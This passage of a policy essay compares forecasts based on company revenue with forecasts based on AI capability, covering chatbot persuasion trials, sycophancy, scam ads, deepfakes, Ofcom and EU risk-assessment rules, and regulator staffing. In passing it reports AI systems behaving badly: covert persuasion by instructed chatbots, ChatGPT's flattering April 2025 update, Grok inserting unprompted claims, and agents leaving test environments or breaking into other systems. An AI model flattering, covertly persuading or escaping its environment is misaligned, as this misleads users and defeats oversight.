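Rarity explains only part of this tenfold gap. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points, so if each argument had worked as well as an open conversation, the average effect would have been about half that of an open conversation. It was about a tenth because the effect among the people it reached was only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. A sentence or two about basic income in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

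A determined company could probably make the chatbot more persuasive, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. But even with instructions alone, people rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they used it about as much as others did during the experiment. A company that earns money from returning users therefore has a reason to avoid covert persuasion, or at least to keep it mild.

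A model's ability to persuade is also a poor guide to which company will try to influence users. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later compared seven models from four companies. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least persuasive.

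The forecast about AI's persuasive ability has largely come true, but the feared effect on elections has not appeared. The election warnings can't be called a false alarm yet, because most had no deadline and people are using chatbots more. Velez and colleagues point out that even a 1-point shift could matter in a close election.

### The eight cases in one table

Several cases involve more than one harm, so the table has more than eight rows. A few lead times end at a different point, which the table gives.

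| Case and harm | Earliest warning | Argued from | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising: paid placement in search and shopping | Brin and Page, 1998 | Revenue | 26 years | Revenue alone |
| Advertising: ads in chatbots | Hitzig, 2026 | Revenue, plus the chatbot's power to persuade | None yet | Too early |
| Social feeds: compulsive use | Tufekci, 2018 | Revenue | 4 years | Revenue alone |
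| Social feeds: angry posts | Tufekci, 2018 (in part) | Revenue and the ranking system | 5 years | Both needed |
| Social feeds: polarisation | Pariser, 2011 | Revenue | None | False alarm |
| Scam ads | None in time | – | None | Neither |
| Companion chatbots: manipulation | Scheutz, 2012 | The seller's motive and the user's attachment | 10 years | Both needed |
| Companion chatbots: children in crisis | Italian regulator, 2023 | What the chatbot said | 1 year | Capability alone |
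| Companion chatbots: sale of chats | None in time | – | None | Neither (provisional) |
| ChatGPT: ordinary sycophancy | Cotra, 2021 | How training rewards approval | 1 year to laboratory tests, 3½ to the April 2025 update | Capability alone |
| ChatGPT: release of the flattering version | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 (in part) | What people and reward models prefer | 18 months | Both needed (low confidence) |
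| Pricing: shared supplier | Ezrachi and Stucke, 2015 | What sellers gain | 7 years to the lawsuits | Revenue alone (low confidence) |
| Pricing: software that learns alone | Ezrachi and Stucke, 2015 | What sellers gain and what machines may learn | 5 years to simulations, 9 to the German petrol study | Both needed |
| Sexualised deepfakes: existence and scale | None in time | – | None | Neither (provisional) |
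| Hacking by AI | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Capability | 7 years | Capability alone |
| Biological attacks with AI | Several | Capability | No attack yet | None yet |
| Agents that leave test environments | Omohundro, 2008 | Capability | 18 years | Capability alone |

Without the false alarm and the two harms that haven't happened, 14 rows remain. Facts about revenue were enough to predict the harm in three, and facts about capability were enough in four. Another four required both, and in the remaining three nobody gave a usable warning. Facts about revenue helped in seven cases and facts about capability in eight. That difference is too small to rank the methods, especially as the harm from shared pricing software is still an allegation.

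A longer lead time does not clearly make a forecasting method better. Brin and Page warned too early for anyone to act at once, while the Italian regulator warned only a year ahead but named a product already on the market.

### Precision and recall

Two statistical measures help explain what the table leaves out: precision, the share of warnings that came true, and recall, the share of harms that somebody had warned of.

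Suppose 20 harms occur in a decade. One group of forecasters issues 12 warnings, of which 9 come true, each about a different harm. Its precision is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and its recall is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. A second group issues 60 warnings, of which 15 come true, again each about a different harm. Its precision is 25% and its recall is 75%. The second group is more useful if a missed harm is a disaster and false alarms do little damage, but the first is more useful if every warning sets off an expensive investigation.

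A reader who sees only a list of successes can infer almost nothing about a forecaster's skill. The cautious group's nine successes could have come from 10 warnings or from 1,000, so its precision could be 90% or 0.9%. There could have been 9 harms in the period or 900, so its recall could be 100% or 1%.

The eight cases have this problem, and adding a few famous failures doesn't fix it, because famous failures are as unrepresentative as the successes. Measuring precision requires collecting a set of warnings before knowing how they turned out, while measuring recall requires drawing a representative sample of harms and then searching for warnings about each.

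The seven scenarios from Brundage and colleagues are the closest thing to a set of capability-based warnings. Only one, the cloned voice, had a well-documented case by their report's horizon of February 2023, a precision of 14%. By late 2026 five had happened, or 71%. But the seven were selected from a longer list, and there is no similar set of incentive-based forecasts, so the comparison can't go further.

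A better test is under way. In late 2025 the panel of 272 experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming society carries on as usual, they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. They put it at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, the race between developers.

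If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Five years without any of them would suggest, but not prove, that the panel was too pessimistic. The risks also overlap, so if a company rushed out a dangerous model and it caused a catastrophe, supporters of each method would count it as a correct prediction. People could also dispute whether some thresholds, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide, had been met.

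### Evidence from incident records

Incident records are a rough substitute for a representative sample of harms. In her review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities. If she is right, capabilities have been a poor basis for forecasting harm.

She first studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways AI leads to harm. Those cases were not a random selection, so she then classified a random sample of 200. AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased output, contributed to 89 of them. In another 48, someone had used AI to do harm, but she could not tell whether its developer had built it for that purpose or the user had misused an ordinary model. The categories overlap because one incident can have several causes.

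Hoffmann supports the claim about capabilities with examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems, but doesn't calculate a correlation. Simple systems may dominate the record because there are more of them. Suppose 5% of 1,000 simple systems and 50% of 10 powerful ones cause an incident in a given year. The database would receive 50 reports about simple systems and 5 about powerful ones, although each powerful system is ten times as likely to cause harm. Her review, published in October 2025, also predates the incidents in summer 2026 in which agents broke into other companies' systems.

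Many of the 89 failures happened because a system was not capable enough. Hoffmann takes the figure as a sign that organisations use AI for work it can't yet do reliably. Someone who looks only for dangerous abilities will miss such harm, but a test of whether the system can do its job may catch it. The finding is stronger evidence against treating computing power as a measure of danger than against technical testing.

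Hoffmann acknowledges that the database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, and that it leaves out harms that build up slowly, such as the effects of companion chatbots on people's relationships. That omission makes it a poor test of incentive-based forecasts, because their clearest success was predicting compulsive use, which builds up slowly. Counting incidents also gives one embarrassing image the same weight as one death.

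Rao and colleagues compared the incidents in the database with the risks that researchers and developers describe. They collected 967 risks listed by researchers and about 460,000 model cards, the documents that describe AI models on Hugging Face. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the risks developers mentioned. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults.

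These shares don't measure recall, because developers could mention every possible misuse once and still devote only 4% of their warnings to it. But the gap suggests that people who know a model well give little thought to who might profit from abusing it. Researchers devoted 18% of their list to social, economic and environmental harms, which made up only 4% of incidents. Those warnings may be false alarms, or the harms may be too gradual to make the news.

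### Harm without sales revenue

Some of the worst failures in Hoffmann's review involved public bodies that sold nothing to the people they harmed. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people got under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many people lost hours of care although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and made mistakes for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the software's supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look.

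The agency had no sales revenue for a forecaster to examine, and the supplier had no obvious reason to want the formula to be wrong. A forecaster could have learned more by asking whether the people affected could notice a mistake or go elsewhere. Disabled people in Arkansas could see that their hours had fallen, but they couldn't see why, and they had no other programme to turn to. Customers can usually leave a shop that serves them badly, and the shop loses money, but Arkansas had no such warning signal.

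The British government cancelled thousands of visas after a testing organisation used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English exam. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers then declared more than half of those tests invalid, although such a high rate should have made them doubt the software. In both cases, a basic accuracy check would have helped more than any study of who was paying.

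Some harms can be predicted by economic reasoning about a company's costs, but not from its revenue model. For example, Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to the expected number of customers, which gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes. The motive was to save on wages, and it would have been the same however Starbucks charged for coffee.

### Hindsight, vagueness and missing dates

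A correct early warning is weak evidence for the method behind it, because when many people make predictions, someone is likely to be right by chance. If 200 commentators each make a different guess about a new technology, and each guess has a 2% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Checking the same person's other predictions is a stronger test. Tufekci's 2018 essay was right about compulsive use, but the evidence for its claim about extreme videos on YouTube is much weaker.

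The four conditions remove some of this bias, but whoever applies them already knows the outcome and may read an old text generously. It would be fairer to ask judges who don't know the outcome to write down what the text predicts. Such judges would be hard to find for famous harms.

Vague warnings make a method look more precise than it is. Tufekci's sentence about inevitable misuse could never fail, because somebody eventually misuses every large collection of data. Rao and colleagues found model cards warning that a model "makes mistakes". Suppose a forecaster issues ten specific warnings, four of which come true, and ten that are too vague to fail. Counting all the vague ones as correct raises precision from 40% to 70%.

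An undated warning can come true but can never count as a false alarm, so including it in a measure of precision biases the result upward. Omohundro's prediction would have looked fanciful in 2015 and looks impressive now. It deserves some credit, because he described a mechanism and did not claim to know when machines would be capable enough. The simplest fix is for forecasters to set a deadline when they make a prediction. If someone else has to add one later, they should do it before looking at the evidence.

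### Companies with the same revenue model

A more serious objection to incentive-based forecasts is that companies with the same source of income often behave differently, as Meta and Google do over scam ads. The objection applies equally to capability-based forecasts, since xAI's rivals also had capable image tools but kept stricter limits on them.

A forecaster can still predict that every ad-funded network will face pressure to accept fraudulent advertisers, just as an insurer can predict that young drivers will have more accidents without knowing which drivers will have them. To predict which company will accept fraudulent advertisers, the forecaster needs evidence about its conduct.

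### Direction, timing, scale and severity

Revenue has predicted the direction of harm well when the company controls the outcome, as with search results and feeds. Forecasts from revenue did worse when the harm also required people to change their beliefs, as with the filter bubble and Cambridge Analytica. Capabilities have predicted direction better than revenue when the harm comes from an outsider, such as a spy, or from the system itself.

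Neither method has been good at timing. Capability forecasts have been too early about AI-run hacking and too late about virology. Tests on existing models have done better over short periods, as they did a few months before the 2025 spying campaign. A change in circumstances, such as the launch of ads or the disappearance of a rival, is a better clue to the timing of harms predicted from incentives than the revenue model itself.

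People who raised false alarms about GPT-2 and election deepfakes based on their capabilities paid too little attention to how often anyone would use them and how many people they would reach. If one open conversation with a chatbot shifted the vote by 21 points among those who had it, but only 1% of voters did, the overall shift would be 0.21 points. Incentives help predict use, since people use a tool more when it is cheap or pays them, but they would not have been enough to predict the volume of Grok's images.

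Revenue is least useful for predicting how severe a harm will be, because victims' losses do not appear in a company's accounts. A capability test can put some upper limit on the damage to expect. For example, a model that can't help a novice grow a virus won't add much to the risk of an epidemic started by novices.

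## Dividing review effort between engineers and economists

A regulator with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide its staff between testing AI models and studying the companies that sell them. Technical review tests what a model can do and how it behaves. Economic review examines a company's revenue, costs, growth targets and internal measures of success. A forecaster would have needed both to predict four of the harms in the comparative table, but the leading AI companies' safety policies rely mainly on technical review.

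The capability thresholds in these policies are useful because a company decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. Managers then have less room to argue about what a test result means when a launch date is close.

Capability thresholds don't help with harm that requires no dangerous ability. In April 2025, OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o perfectly for help with weapons and hacking and still released the version that flattered its users. A company could also set revenue thresholds, for example by promising an outside review once advertising brings in a fifth of its revenue.

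### Britain's duty to consider the business model

British law already requires some economic review. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, search engines and services on which users share content must assess the risk of illegal content, such as fraud or images of child abuse. The assessment must consider the service's business model, according to *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026), guidance from the communications regulator Ofcom. A company that fails to assess the risk properly can face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

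Ofcom's guidance for services on which users share content treats "revenue model and growth strategy" as a risk factor that every company must take into account. Ofcom warns that a company may end up promoting hateful posts, or may remove steps that slow down sharing, if it earns more when people are engaged. Fraudsters may also pay to boost their posts, and a company in a hurry to add users may make its service so easy to join and use that its moderation suffers. Ofcom separately considers a company's "commercial profile", which covers small firms that can't afford good safeguards and firms that grow faster than their moderation teams.

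This is close to the reasoning behind the better incentive-based forecasts, but it has little influence on the result under Ofcom's method. Ofcom tells companies to count their specific risk factors for each kind of harm, since having a large proportion of them may indicate a higher risk. Fraud has 14, including direct messages and hyperlinks. The business model is a general factor, so it isn't counted. A company could write a sentence about its revenue model without changing the rating it gives itself.

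The duty also covers only illegal content. A separate assessment covers lawful content that is harmful to children. Neither covers compulsive use by adults, which was one of the clearest cases where forecasts based on revenue were right.

### The first 104 assessments

Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 assessments the regulator collected in the first year and lists five areas for improvement. According to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, the law firm Katten's summary for its clients, 72 concerned illegal content and 32 concerned risks to children. Most companies identified the risk factors Ofcom expected, but few used them to work out how their own design choices made harm more likely. Companies gave surprisingly little evidence that their safety measures worked, and 69 of the 104 assessments did not name a person responsible.

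Ofcom does not seem to have paid much attention to business models. None of its five areas for improvement mentions them, although one concerns "features, functionalities and other characteristics", which could include them. Two law firms' accounts of the 27-page report, Katten's summary and Wiggin's *What can we learn*, don't discuss them either. Ofcom promised individual feedback to the companies it supervises, so it may have raised the subject in private.

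Regulators can prompt companies to revise their risk assessments. Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns about their assessments, and all of them sent revised versions or more information. Snapchat, one of the 11, submitted a new assessment of illegal content on December 1, 2025. Ofcom found "significant and meaningful change" in it and took no further action, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties*. Snapchat must now adopt safety measures that match the higher risks it has acknowledged.

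The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after a girl whose death it blames on suicide and self-harm material, thinks Ofcom was far too lenient. In *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), the charity points out that no social media platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression, and that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. The charity cites research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen material about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders on six large sites in the previous week.

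A low rating can be honest, because companies rate the risk that remains with their safeguards in place. But they can't justify it that way if they have little evidence that the safeguards work. Wiggin describes a more convincing assessment by a video games company. The company had moderators and user controls but still rated its risk of illegal hate speech as high, because of its size and the number of reports about voice chat.

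Companies have an incentive to rate themselves leniently, since a higher rating brings more obligations. They may be even less candid about their business models. If a company wrote that it earns more when teenagers stay up late, anyone who later sued it could use that statement as evidence.

On April 1, 2026, Ofcom demanded a second round of assessments by the end of July from 30 companies, which run 43 services. Ofcom says in *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) that it will use them to identify gaps and drive improvements. The best evidence that economic review works would be a company changing a growth target or how it charges because of what it found.

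The law's effects on users have been disappointing so far. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reports that Ofcom said in October 2026 that the new measures had not "significantly" changed the number of children suffering harm from social media. The duties had been in force only since July 2025. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped to design the law, told a House of Lords inquiry that a lack of improvement may not mean failure, because new harms keep appearing. But he also said the law allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take, according to the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026).

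Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, told the same inquiry that Ofcom's codes concentrate on what the law specifically mentions, such as removing illegal content and checking ages. If she is right, a general duty to consider the business model will probably achieve little. Ofcom would be more likely to enforce a rule that specified which events require an economic review and which documents a company must produce.

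### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, both every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. According to the preamble, these companies generally design their services to benefit business models that often depend on advertising. The law's list of factors they must examine includes their recommendation and advertising systems, but not revenue models or growth targets. Meta therefore has to consider how it selects ads, but not necessarily how much income it is willing to lose by rejecting fraudulent advertisers.

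The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the AI companies' own policies. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models must assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also define risk levels by what a model can do. How a developer earns money probably matters most for manipulation, since a company that sells advertising may profit from a persuasive model, but the code does not require a separate analysis of revenue sources.

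Another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires the companies it covers to make "necessary modifications" to their business plans and strategies, "where relevant", to prevent or end harm to people. Shift's *Business Model Red Flags Update* presents this as part of a wider trend in regulation. The duty is stronger than Britain's because a company has to change its plans, not just consider them. But since the duty applies only "where relevant", a company can argue that its way of earning money is not the problem.

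### Working through one of Shift's red flags

Shift, a non-profit that works on business and human rights, publishes a list of red flags, which are features of a business model that tend to put people at risk. The first set came out in 2021, and Shift has since updated 14 of the flags to cover AI. Some investors use the flags to screen the companies they own, by matching each flag to particular industries.

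Red Flag 6 concerns companies whose success depends on platforms that connect people or carry their content. Shift's *Business Model Red Flags* (2026) provides questions for the company's leaders, examples of harm, questions for a closer investigation and examples of what other companies have tried. A reviewer could apply it to an invented video app that is popular with teenagers, earns its money from ads, and plans to let any user message any other:

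1. **Check that the flag applies.** Shift lists social media, messaging services and platforms with young users among the higher-risk businesses, so the app qualifies three times over.
2. **Ask about the commercial goal.** Shift suggests asking whether the company reviews how its plans to increase users, engagement and revenue could undermine its efforts to operate responsibly. Suppose managers reply that they expect messaging to raise weekly visits by 10%, and that the team will get a bonus if it does.
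3. **Identify who could suffer.** Shift warns that adults have used chat rooms in online games to groom children. Open messaging would give strangers the same opportunity on this app.
4. **Ask how the company measures safety.** Suppose it counts complaints, but not how many children receive messages from adults they don't know. A child who is being groomed may not complain, so the reviewer asks for the second figure.
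5. **Look for a remedy.** In November 2025 the games company Roblox announced facial age checks and said that children would be able to chat only with people of a similar age. The reviewer proposes a similar limit before launch.

The reviewer has found a motive, a group at risk, a missing measurement and a possible remedy without running any software. But an engineer still has to test whether the age check can tell a 15-year-old from a 19-year-old.

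Shift warns that its examples of remedies don't show whether the remedies worked. Uber and Lyft, for instance, stopped showing drivers information about a passenger's race and gender in the initial ride request, but research from 2020 suggests that drivers continued to discriminate, by cancelling rides after accepting them. A reviewer who checked only the initial request would have thought the problem was solved.

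The tool is more useful for raising questions than for ranking risks. Red Flag 6 fits almost every large platform, so it probably has high recall but low precision. Its examples range from phishing to ethnic cleansing, and Shift doesn't estimate how likely each one is. An investor who relied on the flag alone would have to investigate nearly the whole industry.

Other red flags cover motives that have little to do with how a company charges. Red Flag 11 concerns companies that depend on speed, including AI developers that release products before adding adequate safeguards. Red Flag 22 concerns rewards for higher sales or lower costs, which could lead an AI adviser to recommend whatever earns its owner the most. Economic review therefore needs to cover more than the revenue model, as the Wells Fargo accounts also suggest.

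### An invented example with ten reviewers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agency has ten reviewers. Without them, AI products would cause 100 units of preventable technical harm, which comes from what models can do, and 60 units of revenue-driven harm. Each technical reviewer removes 10% of the technical harm that the others have left, and each economic reviewer removes 25% of the remaining revenue-driven harm. With t technical and e economic reviewers,

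harm left = 100 × 0.9ᵗ + 60 × 0.75ᵉ

Each new reviewer removes less than the one before, because colleagues have already dealt with part of the problem:

| Reviewer | Harm removed by a technical reviewer | Harm removed by an economic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 2nd | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| 3rd | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 4th | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| 5th | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 6th | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 7th | 5.3 | 2.7 |

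The agency does best by picking the ten largest numbers in the table, which gives six technical reviewers and four economic ones. Together they remove about 88 of the 160 units. The last technical reviewer removes 5.9 units and the last economic reviewer 6.3, and moving anyone to the other team would lower the total.

An agency that split its staff five and five would remove almost as much, about 87 units. But if it hired only technical reviewers, it would remove just 65. So the exact split matters little, as long as the agency doesn't neglect one side completely.

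The best split changes if the technical harm is 1,000 units instead of 100. The tenth technical reviewer then removes about 39 units, while the first economic reviewer still removes only 15, so all ten jobs should go to technical review. The agency would have to hire 19 technical reviewers before an economic reviewer became the better choice.

Severity matters most because each reviewer removes a percentage of the harm, so the benefit is proportional to the harm's size. Economic reviewers can prevent at most 60 units of harm, and the first economist would have to remove about 65% of the revenue-driven harm alone to deserve one of the ten jobs. The technical harm doesn't have to be likely, since a 1% chance of a disaster that does 100,000 units of damage also averages 1,000 units.

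Nobody knows the inputs well enough to use this calculation for real staffing. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, the median estimate of epidemic risk was five times higher if AI could match top virologists. If the technical harm in the example were also five times as large, at 500 units, the agency would replace all four economists with engineers. A disagreement about what AI can do could therefore determine whether the agency does any economic review.

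The reviewers' effectiveness is just as uncertain. If each technical reviewer removed only 1% of the 1,000 units, the agency should go back to hiring economists, with eight technical reviewers and two economists. The true percentage would be hard to measure, because there is no record of who prevented a disaster that didn't happen.

The example also assumes that each harm belongs to one team, although several harms in the eight cases required both kinds of knowledge. Suppose that, in addition to the 1,000 and 60 units, the agency can prevent another 200 units of harm only if both teams do their part. Nine engineers would catch about 61% of their part and one economist 25% of the other, so together they would prevent about 31 of the 200 units. Including the 15 units the economist prevents alone, adding the economist would prevent about 46 units, compared with 39 for a tenth engineer. Even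 an agency mainly concerned with disasters may therefore want one economist.

The split also depends on the agency's remit. A consumer protection office can't do much about epidemics, so it has no reason to count them when hiring. The calculation applies best to a government dividing money between agencies, or to an AI company deciding how to staff its own safety team.

### Cheap warnings and the power to act

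Economic review can begin before a product exists, as soon as a company decides how it will charge. OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT more than three weeks before it showed the first ad. An analyst could have spent that time comparing the plan with what happened at Google and Facebook, at the cost of a few weeks' salary. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, and newer models had overtaken those it tested by the time the results came out. An analysis of how a company makes money can stay useful through several generations of AI models.

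An accurate warning may be useless if nobody can act on it. An economist may conclude that advertising gives a video app's owner a reason to keep children watching, but earning money from attention is legal, and few regulators can order a company to charge subscriptions instead. Even the New Mexico judge who ruled against Meta did not order changes to its recommendation algorithms.

Regulators' powers are limited even when a company has broken the law. Ofcom can ask a court for measures that cut off a site's income or block it in Britain, but only while the breach continues. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to Parliament, Ofcom's head of online safety asked for that condition to be removed (Griffiths, 2026). He added that going through the courts would still be too slow in emergencies, and suggested a new power to order urgent temporary action.

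In the example with 100 units of technical harm, suppose companies ignore half of what the economists recommend, so each economist removes 12.5% of the remaining revenue-driven harm instead of 25%. The best split changes only slightly, to seven engineers and three economists, but the total harm removed falls from 88 units to 72. The agency would gain more from legal power over products than from any change in its staff mix.

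Technical findings are easier to act on than findings about the business model. If a model helps a tester break into a computer network, the company can delay the release until it has fixed the problem, and repeat the test to check the fix. Managers may resist, but they have a specific fault to correct. By contrast, a finding that the company's growth target encourages flattery is a criticism of how they run the company.

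Harm that builds up slowly is hard to catch in technical review. Most pre-release tests last days or weeks, which is too short to show whether a companion chatbot makes people withdraw from their friends. A company could regularly run month-long trials like those of Kirk and colleagues, but it would have to know which slow harms to look for.

An economist can help engineers decide what to test. If a company picks the model that brings the most people back, engineers should test the model for flattery and for replies that discourage users from leaving. If the company sells ads by the click, they should check whether answers become less complete when an ad is present. The economist's conclusion about incentives leads to a test with a clear result, which is easier to act on than a general warning. The economist's work is therefore best done early, before engineers choose their tests.

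A good argument against relying on economists to choose the tests is that a company's revenue would not have led anyone to look for AI agents that break out of their test environments. Engineers need time to explore what a model can do without a theory about who would profit. An agency that let economists set the whole testing programme would miss the harms that capability-based methods have the best record of predicting.

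### Events that should trigger an economic review

British law requires a new risk assessment before a company makes a "significant change" to the design or operation of its service. Introducing ads would probably qualify, because it changes what users see. A new growth target may not change anything users can see for months, so a company could argue that it doesn't count. By the time the design has changed, engineers may have spent a year working towards the target, and managers will be reluctant to abandon it.

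A better rule would name commercial events as well as changes to the product. The eight cases suggest these:

| Event | What may change | What to read first |
|---|---|---|
| The company starts to sell ads, or accepts new kinds of advertiser | It may gain from longer use, or from customers it should reject | Forecasts of ad revenue and the rules for advertisers |
| It files to sell shares on a stock market | Managers come under more pressure to show steady growth | The filing, especially its account of risks and measures of success |
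| It adopts a new growth target | Teams favour versions of the product that help to meet it | The target and the bonuses attached to it |
| It makes a paid feature free | Many more people may misuse the feature | Forecasts of use and earlier reports of misuse |
| It begins to run out of money | It may cut safety staff or sell users' data | Cash forecasts and contracts that cover user data |
| Its main rival closes or merges | Users have fewer places to go if the product gets worse | Estimates of market share and plans for prices |

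A stock-market filing is especially useful because anyone can read it, and the company can face legal action if it misleads investors. A company may tell investors that its growth depends on people using its product more often, while telling a safety regulator that it doesn't try to increase use. A reviewer who reads both statements can ask the company to explain the difference.

xAI's decisions in 2025 show how the triggers might have worked. Its new measure of success, "user active seconds", would have prompted a review months before the flood of sexualised images. The free editor on X would have prompted another in December. Neither review would have predicted the number of images, but reviewers could have asked for the safety teams' warnings before the launch. X would have been free to ignore them unless the law also gave the regulator power to delay the feature.

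Six triggers could produce a lot of paperwork, since large companies change their targets every quarter. A regulator could limit this by starting with a review of a day or two and continuing only if the reviewer can describe how the change might link the company's income to a particular harm. It could also exempt small services with no child users. But it should not exempt every company that loses money, because Character.AI never made a profit.

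### Documents a reviewer would need

Public accounts show how much a company earns and, roughly, from what. They don't show how managers use that information when they design a product. For a full review, an economist would need:

- income from each source, with the quantity that customers pay for, such as clicks, messages or months of subscription;
- the measures that decide whether a new version goes ahead, and the results of trials that compared versions;
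- targets and bonus rules for the managers responsible;
- estimates of how much income each proposed safety measure would cost;
- the safety team's budget, and any warnings that managers overruled;
- the cost of serving each user, and how long the company's cash will last.

The estimates of lost income may be the most revealing. Meta's staff had calculated what advertiser verification would cost and how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could give up. Regulators who had seen those figures in early 2025 would have known that Meta was weighing fraud against income, and could have set a fine large enough to change Meta's decision, as Taiwan did.

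Ofcom can already legally require the companies it regulates to provide accurate and complete information on time. Regulators in most other countries would need new powers, and companies would reasonably insist that their prices and plans be kept secret. A leak could help competitors coordinate, as landlords allegedly did with the data they shared through RealPage.

Once companies know which documents trigger a review, some managers will stop writing things down. Others may produce documents to reassure the regulator. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, Ofcom said in 2025 that it was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments, provided they met the legal standard. Reviewers should therefore ask mainly for documents that a company needs to run its business, such as sales forecasts and bonus plans. A company would struggle to sell billions of dollars' worth of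 advertising without a forecast, and giving its sales staff a false one would be risky.
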